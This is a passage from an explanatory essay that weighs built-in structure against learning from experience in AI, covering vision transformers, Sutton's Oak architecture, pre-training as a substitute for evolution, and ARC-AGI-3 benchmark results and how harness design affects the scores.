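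The best-known test of how much structure such a recipe needs used images. A convolutional network scans the whole image with the same small detector. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a 3-by-3-pixel detector fits in 900 positions (30 × 30). Sharing one detector across all of them requires nine weights, while a separate detector for each would require 8,100. The shared detector also gets 900 chances to learn from each image, while a separate detector would get one.

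In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and handles them much as a language model handles words. It also has some built-in structure, because it applies the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours and when that matters. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better than them after pretraining on hundreds of millions.

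Many people concluded that built-in structure helps when data are scarce and gets in the way when they are plentiful. Later work supports the first claim better than the second. Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained competitive vision transformers on the smaller dataset. They showed the network cropped, distorted and recoloured copies of each picture, which teaches it that such changes don't affect what the picture shows. They also used a convolutional network as a teacher. The training data therefore supplied much of the prior that the transformer's design lacked.

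In 2022, other researchers modernised a convolutional network with design choices borrowed from transformers, and it performed as well as transformers of similar size. A year later, DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on an extremely large collection of pictures, and the networks roughly matched vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. The original comparison, which had made convolution look like a handicap on large datasets, was mostly with older convolutional designs and training methods.

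A weak prior therefore clearly requires more data or human effort, while its benefits are less certain. The sample-size formula given earlier guarantees 1% error with about 6,900 fewer examples when a prior shortens the description of the right rule by 100 bits. That saving could be negligible for a company with hundreds of millions of pictures but decisive for a chick with a few days to recognise its mother.

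The history of convolution also shows that opinions about built-in structure can change. Marcus quotes Yann LeCun, the method's best-known developer, as writing in 1989 that good generalisation on real problems requires some built-in knowledge of the task. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need innately, including representations of objects, places and causes. LeCun replied that none had to be innate.

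### Sutton's Oak architecture

These systems learned games, pictures or problems whose answers can be checked. Several researchers now want a machine that learns about everything from experience alone, but so far they mostly have plans.

Sutton presented his plan in a 2025 conference talk. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of the talk, describes an agent whose components all keep learning throughout its life. It builds up its own abstractions in five steps. Consider a household robot:

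1. It constructs a feature, such as whether it is holding a cup.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting that completes the subtask and then stops.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation that will follow.
5. It plans with the model, treating "get hold of a cup" as a single step.

The robot could then build new features from the old ones and repeat the process. Nobody would have to tell it about cups, whereas engineers had to choose the intermediate goals for the walking robots and DreamerV3.

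Oak also gives every weight its own step size, which determines how much the weight changes after an error, and learns these step sizes too. A small example shows the advantage. Suppose a learner predicts a number from ten inputs, each of which is randomly 1 or −1 and independent of the others. Only one input matters, and the number also contains unpredictable noise. After each error, the standard method changes every weight by the step size α times the error times the input. With N adjustable weights, chance fluctuations in those weights eventually add to the squared error a fraction

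αN / (2 − αN)

of the noise's own variance.

| Step size | Added error | Steps to halve the error in the useful weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all ten weights | 100% | About 7 |
| 0.01 for all ten weights | 5% | About 69 |
| 0.1 for the useful weight, 0 for the rest | 5% | About 7 |

A learner with a single step size has to choose between speed and accuracy, but separate step sizes allow both if the learner can find out which inputs matter. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab works on this problem. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab's first research post introduces a method, NetworkIDBD, that learned the real pattern in tests where the standard method fit the noise. The method's inventors reported this result, which concerns one component and doesn't show that an agent can learn about the world in general.

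Sutton is also confident about solving catastrophic forgetting, the problem that networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. The introduction to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's podcast with Sutton and Javed, quotes him as calling it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units. In 2024, Sutton and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which the algorithm kept networks able to learn new things over long periods. This result is valuable, but it addresses the loss of the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting old skills.

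No one has yet built the complete Oak agent. Some parts of Sutton's outline depend on reliable continual learning in deep networks, and for others he has many ideas but no specific proposal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) identifies one of the gaps. It accepts that options are a useful foundation, but points out that an agent with options may still be unable to organise them into a hierarchy, or to interrupt one plan and resume it later. Designers built the hierarchy into most early systems that had one. In one of these, feudal reinforcement learning, high-level managers set tasks for lower-level learners that work on finer details.

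### David Silver's company

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. In April 2025, he and Sutton had published a paper calling for an "Era of Experience", in which AI systems would learn from their own actions over months or years.

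The new company's aim is about as close to the pure possibility claim as any business has come. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual discoveries, with no pre-training.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first round of investment, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rule, will run its reinforcement learning. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports a deal for computing power. The company had no established commercial product in April, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). The news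 up to September concerned money, computers and staff, so outsiders have no results by which to judge the superlearner.

According to Exame, AlphaZero is the main reference for the project, but AlphaZero's method relied on a perfect simulator. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. If it had played one game at a time and each had taken an hour, as a game between people might, training would have taken about 5,000 years. An agent that learns from the physical world can't speed that world up, though many robots could learn at once and share what they learn.

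### Open-ended worlds

A simulated world with an unlimited supply of tasks might provide some of the missing variety. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world whose software generated vast numbers of landscapes, objects and goals. The agents started with random weights and no human examples. The training system gave each agent tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time. After training, the agents could make progress in many games they had never played, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag, and they tended to experiment when they didn't know what to do.

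XLand shows that an agent can learn fairly general habits from scratch if its experience is varied enough. But engineers wrote the software that generated the tasks, and every game involved moving around among simple objects and other players. The agents could learn only about things this software could produce.

Sutton and Javed think every simulator has this weakness. Their big world hypothesis, as Sequoia Capital summarises it, applies to simulators as well as agents, and Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a learner meant to know about everything has to get its experience from the real world, in real time. An efficient learner could then matter more than a fast simulator, which helps explain why Oak Lab has started with step sizes.

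## Pre-training as a substitute for evolution, and what each side predicts

Learning from the physical world is slow, so most AI companies start by training their systems on human writing. Karpathy jokingly calls this first phase, pre-training, "our crappy evolution", but he seriously claims that it is why today's systems can learn by trial and error at all. Sutton disputes this claim.

### Two ways past the cold start

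Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, and random movements or key presses rarely produce any. Karpathy calls this the cold start problem. In his view, evolution solves it for the foal by providing useful connection strengths, and pre-training solves it for a language model by adjusting billions of weights to fit human text. Every token of text supplies a correction, whereas a reward may come only after hundreds of actions. Once the model can do something sensible, reinforcement learning can improve it. Karpathy calls pre-training only "one candidate solution".

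Zador made a similar comparison in 2019. He described evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. An animal's behaviour therefore draws on data from its ancestors' lives as well as its own, while a network that starts with random weights gets everything from training. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". If he is right, we can't show that children learn more efficiently than networks just by counting the examples each has seen.

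Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* attempts to count the ancestral data. A line of parents and children who heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words in total, compared with about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. But the two totals count different things, because a language model adjusts its weights to fit all of its text, while the words people hear affect the genome only through who survives and how many children they have. If a generation lasts 25 years, each one hears about 180 million words.

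### Knowledge, or a way of learning

Patel's point that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge also counts against this analogy, because pre-training passes on the knowledge itself. But he suggested that the analogy could still hold, because pre-training might teach a model how to learn.

Karpathy replied that pre-training gives a network facts but also develops general procedures, because predicting text well requires them. One result is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input text while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the text pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 7 and 3 with 9, and then gives 4. A model that answers 11 has found the rule "double it and add 3". Karpathy recalled research in which a network trained on such pairs seemed to do something like gradient descent internally, reducing an error step by step, as in ordinary training. He thinks language models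 may do this too, but says that nobody really knows.

The analogy between pre-training and evolution holds despite Patel's objection if pre-training can pass on a way of learning. The analogy is also stronger because evolution can pass on more than a learning algorithm. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed genomes gave simulated cheetahs a working gait, while Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks started no better than untrained ones but learned faster.

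Grimmer shows mathematically how one process could produce both results. In his model, an animal's genes set its network's initial weights and its learning rule. In each generation, selection moves the average genes in the direction that most increases the logarithm of fitness, with a larger step when the population varies more. Engineers train networks in the same way, apart from some random noise.

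He then assumes, much as Shuvaev and colleagues did, that every mistake in childhood carries a risk of death, so selection favours good performance throughout learning. A small change in the genes affects an animal's chance of survival through both the initial weights and the learning rule, and Grimmer's equation has a separate term for each. The sizes of these terms depend on the environment. If the predators change from one generation to the next, a bird could benefit from inheriting the ability to see edges, but it would still have to learn which shapes are dangerous. Grimmer's result is a mathematical derivation, not an experiment, and it assumes asexual reproduction and a fixed network layout. It shows that evolution could supply both knowledge and a way of learning, but it does not show how much of each a zebra inherits.

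Karpathy suspects that a pre-trained model's knowledge partly hinders it. He told Patel that agents poorly handle anything unlike the internet data they were trained on, perhaps because they rely too much on memory. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

### Whole weights and a narrow genome

Even if pre-training and evolution both pass on knowledge and a way of learning, they pass on very different amounts of information. Engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy all or most of its weights, as Zador points out, while an animal's inheritance has to fit in its genome.

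Pre-training also has a bottleneck. Patel calculates that the weights of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes nearly 17 bits. Text is partly predictable, so it carries less information than that, but still far more than the weights could store word for word. Karpathy describes what the model retains as a "hazy recollection" of the internet.

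Pre-training can still pass on much more information than the genome can. A model easily learns from it that Paris is the capital of France, but no child inherits that fact. The analogy works in that both processes make trial and error workable, but it is much weaker for what they pass on.

### Why Sutton rejects the head start

Sutton doesn't accept that human text gives a model a useful prior. He told Patel that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, so there must be some way to check it. A reinforcement learner can check whether an action brought reward, but a language model in ordinary use gets no such feedback. He therefore thinks its training can't count as prior knowledge.

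Patel answered that reinforcement learning had since given these models goals, such as solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a mathematician works out what follows from given assumptions, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

Sutton's argument is weaker once a model moves on to tasks with checkable results, because a model whose first attempts are right 5% of the time has a useful prior, whatever its earlier training was for. Sutton also argues from history. He concedes that starting with human knowledge needn't be harmful, but says that in practice it always has been, because researchers get attached to it and others overtake them with methods that make better use of computation. Karpathy illustrates this view with AlphaGo, which started from human games and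 lost to AlphaZero, which trained without them.

### Predictions that results could check

Like Sutton, people who build on language models expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but they disagree with him about where that learning should start. The table shows what each side's arguments imply for four questions, though neither side has turned these implications into dated forecasts.

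| Question | Learning from experience alone | Starting with a strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Can an agent without human data get past the cold start in an open environment?** | Yes, with good learning methods and enough experience | Not in practice, with any algorithm we have |
| **Will growing computation overtake built-in structure and human data?** | Yes, as in chess and Go | Only partly, and human abilities may require a brain-like design |
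| **Can pre-trained models learn new tasks on the job?** | No, they need a new architecture | Yes, after further engineering |
| **Does physical skill need a prior like the one evolution supplies?** | No, animals learn to move by trial and error | Yes, as the zebra shows |

The right-hand column combines the views of Zador and Karpathy. Of the two, only Zador thinks a machine must resemble a brain to match human abilities. Karpathy still believes in the bitter lesson, but as an ideal that engineers may never fully reach, and he gives his opinions with "double digit percent uncertainty".

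### Learning unfamiliar games

Some of the best evidence on whether pre-trained models can learn new tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and must discover what each action does, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require only the kind of core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants.

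ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model loses points if it takes more actions than the baseline, so the score measures how much experience it needs as well as whether it succeeds. People can solve every game, but an individual's score is often well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

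When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's model of that name. In September, OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%.

Many people saw a higher figure for Astra, 99.9%, which came from a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of letting it overflow. The table gives Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons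 before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning set to none, the adapter still beat the best Standard result by 34 points. News reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still about an eightfold increase in a few months.

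OpenAI had already found in July that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its complaint about the harness is fair, since a person playing the game can remember why she made her last move. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with a working memory.

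Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That criticism seems too strong for this test, because the adapter helps the model remember but doesn't explain the games.

### What the games say about Sutton's claims

Sutton told Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it doesn't adjust when something unexpected occurs. Astra's play is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that checked its predictions against its observations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels,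 and about half as many on average.

These results also weaken Karpathy's complaint that agents cope badly with anything unlike the internet. But the games may have become more familiar to the models than their designers intended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained its model's improvement, and suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. A model trained on many similar games would have relevant experience that an ordinary player lacks.

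Astra did not learn from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not report how much each contributed to the score. The result is therefore evidence for Karpathy's whole recipe, in which reinforcement learning follows pre-training, rather than for pre-training on text alone. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to a copy of the network with random weights.

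Astra needed little experience of each game, but it used a lot of computation. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Sutton could also point out that the games are small and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize agrees that the games don't represent the real world's complexity and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

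### Learning that lasts longer than a game

A new employee has to remember for years what she learns in her first week. The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure this kind of long-term memory, because on the Standard harness a model's notes last only as long as the game and its weights don't change. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that you can't just tell these systems something and expect them to remember it. He listed this among the problems he thought would take about a decade to solve.

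Simply extending the model's working memory would take a lot of storage. Patel calculated that Llama 3 stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it is given, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights hold per token of training data. That helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter it has just been given but gives only vague answers about most books in its training data. An agent that took in one token a second for 16 hours a day would accumulate 21 million tokens in a year. At Llama 3's rate, they would fill 6.7 terabytes, nearly 50 times the size of the model.

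An agent can save space by condensing its history or writing notes. Karpathy regards such notes as a form of learning outside the weights. Astra's 62.7% shows how much notes can help a model within one game. But it is much harder to write down how to balance on a bicycle than to note that a certain door needs a red key, so methods that let a network keep changing its weights, such as continual backprop, still matter.

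Sutton's side was therefore wrong if it meant that a pre-trained model can't learn a new task through interaction. But it may still be right that these models need a different architecture to accumulate skills over months. None of the games lasts long enough to test that.

### Starting without human data, and the effect of more computation

The results so far favour Karpathy on the cold start. DreamerV3 reached diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, but people chose its twelve milestones, and XLand's agents learned only from tasks that its software could generate. Neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable Intelligence has yet shown an agent that learns about the world in general from its own experience. The small teams competing on ARC-AGI-3 can't afford the largest models, but a pre-trained model still came first among their open-source entries in June. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize,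 2026) describes it as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

This record shows only what has worked so far, so it can't settle what is possible. Karpathy thinks researchers, himself included, turned to agents too early in the 2010s, before networks could represent enough about the world. Sutton might say something similar about his own approach, which still lacks reliable methods for continual learning in deep networks.

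Sutton also expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that depend on human text. That hadn't happened by October 2026, though he gave no date. He told Patel that language models might prove to be another case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also contain a lot of human knowledge, and the supply of text is limited. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning after pre-training, which is a move toward learning from experience, but they still train the models on human text first.

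The evidence on built-in structure is mixed. When Astra could run code, it built its own search procedures, planners and models of each game. Engineers would once have written such tools by hand, so this fits Sutton's advice to let systems find their own solutions. But the memory features that engineers added raised Astra's score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%. These features help with any long task and contain no knowledge of the games, so Sutton could reasonably count them as general methods he accepts.

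Grimmer argues that the bitter lesson counts against structure that people write by hand, not against innate structure in general. In his view, an engineer who writes a network's learning rule makes the same mistake as one who writes grammar rules for it. Large-scale simulated evolution could find both the starting weights and the learning rule, and Oh and colleagues' search for a learning rule was a step towards this. These networks would start with much innate structure and still support Sutton's case for relying on computation.

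### Zador's 2019 claims about what AI could not do

Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since made that claim out of date for language and reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Common sense is harder to measure, but a system that can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions has at least some of it.

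The systems that did this are large transformers, pre-trained on human data and improved by reinforcement learning. They didn't need a genomic bottleneck or a detailed copy of the brain's design, which counts against Zador's argument that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. He compared AI to an aeroplane, which flies faster than any bird but can't dive into the water to catch a fish. Karpathy uses the same comparison more optimistically, suggesting that language models may stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. Zador could reply that these models learned from what people had written, and so picked up some of the brain's solutions without copying its structure.

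Zador also recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first, since human intelligence might then be only a small step away. AI has instead become good at mathematics while still unable to do most of what a mouse does. A passage Zador quotes from the roboticist Hans Moravec helps explain this order. Moravec thought that abstract reasoning seems especially difficult only because humans acquired it recently, whereas evolution has been improving perception and movement for a billion years.

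Zador's claims about physical skill have held up better. He wrote that nobody could build a machine capable of "building a nest, or stalking prey, or loading a dishwasher". The last example is out of date, because in September 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. The robot's controller started from a network pre-trained on internet data and then learned from examples of people operating the robot remotely. Sutton and Karpathy agree that animals never learn this way. The video also doesn't show how often the robot would succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen.

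Building nests and catching prey are harder, because a bird has to build with whatever twigs it finds and a cat has to respond to an animal that is trying to escape. Zador's statement still looks right for both, and so does his broader view that machines lack the all-round physical competence of a dog or a mouse.

A robot may not need the particular prior that evolution gave animals. The four-legged robots described earlier learned to walk from random weights, with help from joint limits or carefully designed rewards. Figure's robot got its prior from human data. So far, engineers have supplied some kind of prior for each of these skills, but a different one each time.
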